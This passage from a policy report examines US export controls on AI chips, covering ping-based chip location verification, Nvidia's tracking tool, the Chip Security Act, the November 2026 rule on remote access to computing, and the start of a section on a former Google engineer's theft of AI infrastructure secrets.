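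CSIS considers BIS to have too few resources for the scale of the problem. It recommends more investigators, better software for analysing supply chains, and attachés in transshipment hubs. It also says that closer work with customs and export-control authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong would help.

The agency has instead relied on deterrence. Penalties for violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), which proposes ways to keep the compliance burden manageable, also describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Larger fines may persuade an established American company to check its customers more carefully, but they are unlikely to deter a shell company whose owners plan to close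 it after a few shipments, or a broker beyond the reach of US courts. Less outreach also makes honest mistakes more likely, especially in small firms without export lawyers.

### Cost and lost sales

Companies object that they bear the cost of tighter checks. BIS estimated that its 2025 foundry rule would add 375 licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or only about 184 hours of form-filling for the whole industry. The estimate leaves out the work of investigating customers and the sales that companies lose while they wait for an answer. In its discussion of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chips to have location checks, CSIS also lists the overheads of audits, incident-response planning, and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams. Companies get no obvious commercial benefit in return.

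Lost sales are the larger worry. South Korea's Electronic Times reported fears for Samsung's chip-making business and for the country's packaging companies, six of which are on the approved list. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor count, and those in the affected countries must now get BIS approval or have their orders treated as controlled. CSIS also warns that customers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may turn to suppliers they see as more neutral if American chips come with too much US oversight. It adds that China has used earlier controls to justify heavy investment in its own chip companies.

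Supporters of tighter checks reply that the existing ones have failed. BIS wrote in 2025 that the danger of designers lying about their chips was "not hypothetical", citing persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Backers of the Chip Security Act argue that even modest checks after a sale would make smuggling more expensive and give investigators leads. On lost sales, BIS pointed out that designers in Taiwan and allied countries provide the vast majority of the factories' revenue, and that most could carry on without a licence.

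That is a good answer for TSMC as a whole, but not for a legitimate start-up in Kuala Lumpur. The rule is meant to block orders from Chinese designers, but the Malaysian firm loses business because BIS cannot easily tell it apart from a front company. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia has also begun to promise more checking of its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced expanded export-control and national-security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), days before Huang faced questions in Congress about Megaspeed.

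## Can a chip prove where it is?

If the indictment in *Liaw* is right, the smugglers forged the paperwork, copied the labels and had time to prepare for the inspections. A working chip's response time is harder to fake. In ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

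More familiar ways of finding a device do not suit AI chips. Mulligan explained in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that satellite positioning signals often can't get through data centre walls. They are also cheap to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. A device that works out its own position relies on the signals it receives, which the owner of a smuggled chip controls.

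### From delay to distance

An unsigned technical paper that builds on the think tank's work and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how such a system could work. In outline:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip's hardware and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
2. An operator sets up "landmark" servers in known places, usually by renting them from cloud companies.
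3. A landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so the owner can't replay an old answer.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
6. It repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion on the network can only make a reply slower.
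7. Other landmarks do the same, and the operator works out where the chip could be from all the results.

Most AI chips cannot connect to the internet on their own, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays their messages. That processor must not be able to sign the messages for the chip, or the chip could be somewhere else.

Each measurement gives an upper limit on the distance between the chip and the landmark:

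maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign. A cautious operator subtracts only the shortest time in which any chip could sign, since subtracting more would make the limit too tight. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre.

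Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is near Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore landmark in 5 milliseconds. Signals travel at most 300 km per millisecond, so even if it replied instantly, the chip is at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 = 17.3 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia, so the result does not confirm the declared address.

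| Fastest reply | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal travels faster than it would in fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

The owner can delay a chip's reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but cannot make it travel faster than light. The owner can therefore make a chip in Shenzhen appear further from Singapore than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one rules out very little, because a smuggled chip can produce the same delay as a legitimate chip on a bad connection. IAPS suggests a hard time limit, after which the operator treats a chip's location as unconfirmed. For Singapore the limit would have to be below 17 milliseconds, or below 13 if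 signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km away.

Chips that are where they should be will sometimes miss such a limit, because internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks instead of straight lines. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS researchers thought that a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were close enough. Using the speed of light in fibre would clear more of them, but a smuggler with an unusually fast private connection might then beat the test.

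The unsigned paper proposes calibration as a compromise. The landmarks ping each other across known distances, and the operator draws a limiting curve that holds for about 95 per cent of the measurements. This gives tighter limits that suit local conditions, but they are statistical, and only the vacuum limit is physically impossible to beat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another statistical method, which uses past measurements to find the chip's most likely position.

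### Tests on real chips

Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that the demonstration used Google Cloud servers, which suggests that a landmark network would need little new hardware.

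For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented Nvidia chips as ordinary customers and tried to check where the machines were without the owner's help. They measured reply times between a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, and 30 landmarks. The smallest area they could narrow its location to was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine false locations, from Sydney to New York, but not Reykjavik.

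Measuring in the other direction, from many small devices around the world towards the chip, gave much better results. For a B200, 169 devices replied, and one was discarded because it reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre its provider named, and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed (200 km per millisecond) gives 200 × 0.79 ÷ 2 = 79 km. For an older V100 chip, 167 devices located it only to within 270 km, mainly because the nearest one was much further away.

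Tests on ordinary servers support the same conclusion. The unsigned paper cites an experiment in Europe that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a similar result in the United States using 450. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait. The paper says that South Korea's border with North Korea and the area between Taiwan and China would need especially dense coverage.

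These measurements show that the physics works over the real internet, at least in well-connected places, but none of them involved an owner who was trying to cheat. There is much less evidence on how the method holds up against a smuggler with money and engineers.

### Nvidia's version

Nvidia announced its own tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The optional software let customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip was in. Avellar and Grunewald say it estimates location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, and the feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

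On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool part of its expanded compliance programme. Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free software, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It will also send people to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. In South-East Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

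The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported a comparable number. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover a front company that poses as a manufacturer or research institute, and a reseller may never put the chips online.

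Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, since it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times.

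### If someone copies the key

The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler forwards the challenge from Singapore to the real chip in Shenzhen and sends the signed reply back, the detour takes at least 17 milliseconds, and the delay reveals that the chip is not in Singapore. But if the smuggler can copy the key, a decoy in Singapore can sign the challenge in time while the chip runs in China.

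James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia's documents put the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less reassured. They point out that Nvidia did not design this part of its security system to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory, which is exactly the position a smuggler is in. (Happel works for TamperSec, a security company, and may have a commercial interest in the problem.)

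Their alternative is to identify a chip by its manufacturing flaws. No two chips are identical, and small differences affect the order in which parts of a chip update the same number when they all try at once. Tee and Happel recorded these patterns on 24 rented H200 chips, with ten runs for each of two challenges. They used eight runs to register each chip and two to test whether they could recognise it. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

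That result is promising, but it covers a small number of chips, and exporters have shipped hundreds of thousands. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because each run took about 2.9 seconds, while replies from near Singapore and from Shenzhen differ by only about 12 milliseconds, or 0.4 per cent of that. If the run time varies by more than this, or if a smuggler speeds it up slightly, the change could hide the extra distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge the problem and say that the method needs much more testing against attackers.

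The landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controls one can report false times. The unsigned paper suggests spreading them across several providers and combining their results in a way that tolerates a few bad ones.

### Chips that never answer

A chip can respond to pings only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. The new owner of a diverted chip can also block the landmarks' messages, so pings will not find it later.

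The system can detect that a chip has failed to respond, provided that somebody keeps a register of which chips should respond and from where. In *Liaw*, the servers allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes while non-working replicas took their place. The replicas' labels could satisfy an auditor who read serial numbers, but a box without a working chip cannot sign a challenge. Regular pings checked against a register would have shown within weeks that the servers weren't responding, without a site visit. The servers would still have been in China, though, and the missed pings would not have shown investigators where they were.

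Some legitimate chips also don't respond. Military contractors and banks may keep sensitive machines off the internet, and most data centres have firewalls that block unexpected messages, so the owner has to allow messages from the landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, proposes on-site audits for offline sites.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another way to check a chip without relying on the network. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by courier to the nearest US embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to China would be unlikely to get back in time. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, a request for 22 would include at least one missing chip about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Data centres already swap out faulty chips, and in a study of 1,056 chips at an American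 supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. CSET considers pings more robust than mail-in checks, although it would still send inspectors to follow up leads.

### What happens after a failed check?

Most failed checks will probably have innocent causes, because cables break and networks reroute traffic. If an operator checks 100,000 chips every day and one in a thousand answers too slowly despite being in the right place, there will be about 100 false alarms a day. Waiting for three failures in a row would eliminate nearly all of these if failures were independent, but they tend to come in groups, since one rerouted cable slows the responses from every chip in a building. The unsigned paper therefore recommends comparing results over hours or days, and examining the network route, before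 opening an investigation.

Someone then has to follow up. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give the agency enough resources for its work. They suggest using pings as a cheap first screen, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work, though no such accreditation exists yet.

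The more drastic option, which IAPS discusses, is a chip that would slow down or stop working when nobody could verify its location. Unlike a report to BIS, this would make a smuggled chip much less valuable. But a broken cable or a faulty landmark could also shut down a hospital's servers. The unsigned paper would allow such automatic penalties only after thorough testing.

The checks themselves look cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Those estimates exclude investigations and customers' own costs. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

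### The Chip Security Act

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42 to 0 in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

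The Chip Security Act is not yet law. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, the Act is included in the negotiated text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026. On 9 December the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers still to come. The defence bill nearly always passes, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

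The version that the committee approved requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, but it does not require pings. The Secretary of Commerce would choose among several kinds of mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists location signals, site inspections, and company attestations. An attestation here is a signed declaration, not the cryptographic signature that a chip produces.

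These options differ greatly in strength. A declaration from the buyer is close to the end-use statements that exporters already collect, so the Act would change little if Commerce accepted declarations alone. Supporters can argue that declarations alone are not enough, because the committee asked for "reliable verification" to the maximum extent practicable.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's text with the original. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the relevant clauses. The deadlines had become much longer:

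| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
| Require reports to BIS of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms found appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

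If the committee's deadlines survived the negotiations and the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, and a stronger one might not arrive until the end of 2030, though Commerce could move faster. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delay. The committee's text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip. This option may matter more than the choice of mechanism, because without such a record nobody can tell which chips have stopped reporting.

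Rehman also objects to the phrase "periodic on-site audits". A periodic visit need not be a surprise, and buyers who know it is coming could stage it, as the brokers in *Liaw* allegedly did. The bill does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix the problem in its own rules by requiring short notice and random dates. Avellar and Grunewald would also have inspectors check the identity of the people showing them round against a list the company supplied in advance.

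### Is compulsory tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

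Foster has an interest in the bill and is the only source for the conversation, but other evidence supports his account. By May 2025 Nvidia had acknowledged that a system sending limited data on a chip's location would be technically feasible to develop, as Mulligan reported. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for a class of customers, which it would hardly have done if it thought the technology infeasible.

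A fairer criticism is that the technology is untested. Trade associations have argued that developers should validate it at global scale before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this is circular, because companies that oppose deployment will never produce the deployment evidence they demand. To resolve this, CSET proposes that regulators first let each company use the form of location check it prefers, compare the results, and then decide whether to prescribe one. The committee's menu of options would allow this.

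Companies that sell location verification have money at stake, as chip makers do. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and argues that existing technology can verify where chips are. GeoComply sells such technology, and its web page *Location verification for export controls* offers demonstrations to companies worried about chip smuggling. Its claims about feasibility deserve the same caution as the chip industry's claims to the contrary.

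### Backdoors, kill switches and lost buyers

Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials a way to read encrypted communications, but the comparison is weak if the system only sends pings. A landmark records that a particular chip signed a number and how long the signature took. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan that this would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip. Supporters add that people already carry phones that can report their location, and that owners can remotely disable a stolen iPhone.

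Verifying a chip's location still carries some security risks. New software on the chip can contain mistakes, and attackers can probe every opening in a firewall. A central register of the world's most powerful chips would also interest foreign spies. These risks come from building the system badly, and engineers can reduce them by keeping the location software separate from the rest of the chip and limiting what it can receive.

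Unlike location verification, a kill switch would let someone other than the owner disable the chip, so a thief or hostile government that gained control of the switch could do great damage. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors, Nvidia said they contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer points out that location pings need neither, and that the bill did not require either one.

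But foreign buyers may reasonably worry that if they accept location software today, a later law could allow the same key and connection to be used to switch their chips off. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. In November 2026 he said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have an operating licence before it could connect.

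Nvidia mainly fears that this kind of doubt will reduce its sales, the same risk that CSIS sees in heavier US oversight generally. The counter-argument is that without location checks, buyers in places with a smuggling problem may get no chips at all. IAPS argues that reliable checks could reduce the need for broad bans and licence requirements covering whole countries, and Mulligan suggests that they could ease sales to countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia's new requirement for overseas neoclouds will provide an early test of these predictions about buyers, although many neoclouds may accept the software only because they have no equally good supplier.

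Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location tracking is not feasible at scale, a claim that Nvidia's own programme already puts in doubt. It also argues that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it, an objection that better engineering cannot resolve. A processor in Singapore would reply to the landmark equally fast whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

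## What if the chips stay put and the computing is rented?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company barred from buying an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia or Norway. The rented chips would pass any location check because they never moved. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

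The gap became a political problem in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American ones. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware, and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. BIS's enforcement staff then began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was unclear whether the agency could restrict these rentals, since its powers concern the movement of goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS authority over cloud computing, but the Senate had not.

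### A licence for the hardware, not the service

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids much of this difficulty by regulating what happens to the chips. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the sender has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case.

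Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores facts or avoids learning them. A seller therefore takes a risk by not asking who a data centre's tenants are.

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. With the H100's score of 15,824, the limit in chips is:

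12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can supply up to 758 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each, without crossing the limit. For the newer B200, TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the limit at around 330 chips, which implies a score of about 36,000 per chip.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule treats "linked data centres" as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that developers already spread their largest clusters over several sites because single sites run short of power and cooling. A Chinese company could still try to rent just under the limit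 from several unrelated operators. But to train one large model on all those chips, it would need fast connections between the sites, which might make them count as linked.

The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese-owned customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if that party had no part in the original export. The control covers foreign-made servers even if American chips make up little of their value, because the usual minimum-content thresholds do not apply.

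Operators that were already supplying such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that needs a new generation of chips every year or two.

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for an online shopper or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers these less dangerous than other AI systems. Systems that generate text, images, video or code don't qualify. The exception also comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Those conditions matter because the same servers can run both kinds of system. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, for example, has an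 obvious use for recommender systems and also develops generative models.

### A data centre with two Chinese-owned tenants

Suppose a data centre in Finland rents out H100s to three companies:

| Tenant | Registered in | Ultimate parent in | H100s | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games company | Singapore | China | 400 | 6,329,600 |
| AI start-up | Ireland | China | 350 | 5,538,400 |
| Car maker | Germany | Germany | 1,000 | 0 |
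| Total | | | 1,750 | 11,868,000 |

Both Chinese-owned tenants count because of their parent companies, although neither tenant is registered in China. Their combined total is just below 12,000,000. The operator could rent them one more eight-chip server without a licence, but a second would take them over the limit and require one, even if that server had been in the building for years.

The total can also change without the operator doing anything. If the car maker lends 100 of its chips to a cloud reseller that uses them to train a model for a laboratory in Beijing, those chips count as indirect access and the total rises to about 13.5 million. If the games company used its 400 chips only to recommend products, and met the conditions, those chips would presumably drop out of the calculation.

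This example adds the two tenants' computing together, as a cautious operator would. An operator could argue that each tenant has a separate allowance, because BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing supplied to "companies" but the background section refers to "an entity". Each tenant's share is also harder to determine if they all draw on a shared pool of chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing for Chinese-owned customers from the rest, and identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing as key issues for public comment.

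### Who is the tenant?

Cloud companies have always checked whether customers can pay. The new duty to look for owners in D:5 countries or Macau also requires an operator to trace each tenant's ownership to its ultimate parent, ask resellers who their customers are, keep a running total for every group of linked sites, and repeat the checks when a tenant changes owners or asks for more chips. The chip exporter needs the same information from the operator before shipping.

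BIS had already used a narrower version of this idea. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, allowed sales only if the recipient had "Know Your Customer" procedures, like those banks use, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The simplest way for a Chinese parent company to avoid notice is to rent through a foreign subsidiary. The British cloud company Nscale rented more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, about six times the new limit, to Spring, a Singapore company that belongs to ByteDance. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The rental predates the rule, and the omission doesn't mean that Nscale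 was unaware of ByteDance's involvement. But Spring accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and an operator that depends so heavily on one customer has little reason to look for problems with it.

Intermediaries are harder to trace to a Chinese company than subsidiaries are, because they may have no Chinese owner. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, anyone checking the company running the chips would also have to find out whom it was running them for. A customer can also use nominee shareholders, who hold shares for someone else, or move its headquarters to a third country while its staff and main investors remain in China. The licence requirement depends on where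 a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are, so a large Chinese minority stake should prompt questions but does not trigger the requirement by itself.

Chinese companies' US subsidiaries may be another gap. BIS describes section 744.24 as a control on overseas data centres, and on 12 November senators had asked the Commerce Department to deal with US-based subsidiaries as well.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

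Besides setting requirements for the future, the rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If those rentals were lawful, an operator only needs a licence to continue them. But if BIS decides that some of them broke the rules in force at the time, it could seek penalties for business the operator believed was permitted.

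The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the operators a good argument. Wiley states flatly that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places to which exporting the hardware would have required a licence. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, which implies that the old requirement did not cover everything the new one does. The opinions would be less help to an operator that obtained its chips by lying about who would use them.

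BIS's authority over existing services is also open to challenge. BIS can license the export when a company ships new chips to a data centre, but when an operator gives a new customer access to chips already installed there, BIS has to treat the change of use as a transfer. Nobody has tested that interpretation in court. The rule is also unusual because, according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that another body had written.

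### How much computing did Chinese companies rent?

BIS did not quantify the practice when it announced the rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted, and the best estimates come from outside government. Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, in Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that these firms would have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. It expected the later figure to be about a third of China's AI computing, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

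The two estimates are roughly consistent. If 1 million H100-equivalents are 30 per cent of the total, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million altogether. Rented chips would outnumber the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimated smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, although that figure is a year older.

These capacity estimates do not show how much of the capacity Chinese companies used for training. Developers also need many chips to run finished models for users. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run models when it looked for Nvidia chips in European data centres, but it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers to access Nvidia chips*.

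The most specific evidence on training also concerns Moonshot. People familiar with the company's plans told The Business Times that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. If development speed depended only on the number of chips, that would mean Moonshot did at least half of its work on rented foreign hardware. Staff, data and algorithms matter too, so the estimate is rough, and it relies on unnamed sources and covers only one company.

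### The first weeks

Large Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of its models. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. The Chinese government called the controls "economic coercion".

Lenders and suppliers also became cautious. Kok and colleagues reported that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Some Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is consistent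 with Chinese demand disappearing, but a 7 per cent fall in one index over a few weeks could have other causes.

President Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November when he said that the United States was not letting data centres go to other countries because China would take them all. The rule contains no such ban, and he said he had not briefed his officials.

Chinese companies cannot easily replace the rented chips with domestic ones. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98 per cent of capacity, and that buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. He expected Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups like Moonshot might have to rent from these larger rivals.

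It is too early to separate the rule's effect from other pressures. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and a person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could push the launch into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

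## How do AI capabilities leak from companies, and what stops it?

Controls on chips and rented computing are designed for a Chinese developer that has to do its own research and training. A developer can skip some of that work by obtaining an American company's confidential designs, its model weights, or enough of its model's answers to imitate the model, which is called distillation. Theft by insiders is the best documented, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Much less is public about stolen weights, and distillation is hard to see from outside because it can look like ordinary use by a paying customer.

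### A Google engineer's notes

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and helped develop its AI data centres. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the trade secrets among them, which covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding took information about how to build the machine that trains AI models, not a trained model.

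He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, exported the notes as PDF files and uploaded them, according to The Wire China's report on the trial. Google's software for catching such uploads relied partly on contextual information, such as a document's author and the folder it came from, which pasting removed. It also had to sort through the six million uploads and downloads it recorded each day.

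In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered to make him chief technology officer. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google.

Google came close to catching Ding in December 2023. Its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees, and suspected that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator called him by video while he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Ding had left his badge with his intern, who swiped it at the office to make him appear present. His laptop's network address showed that he was in China, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

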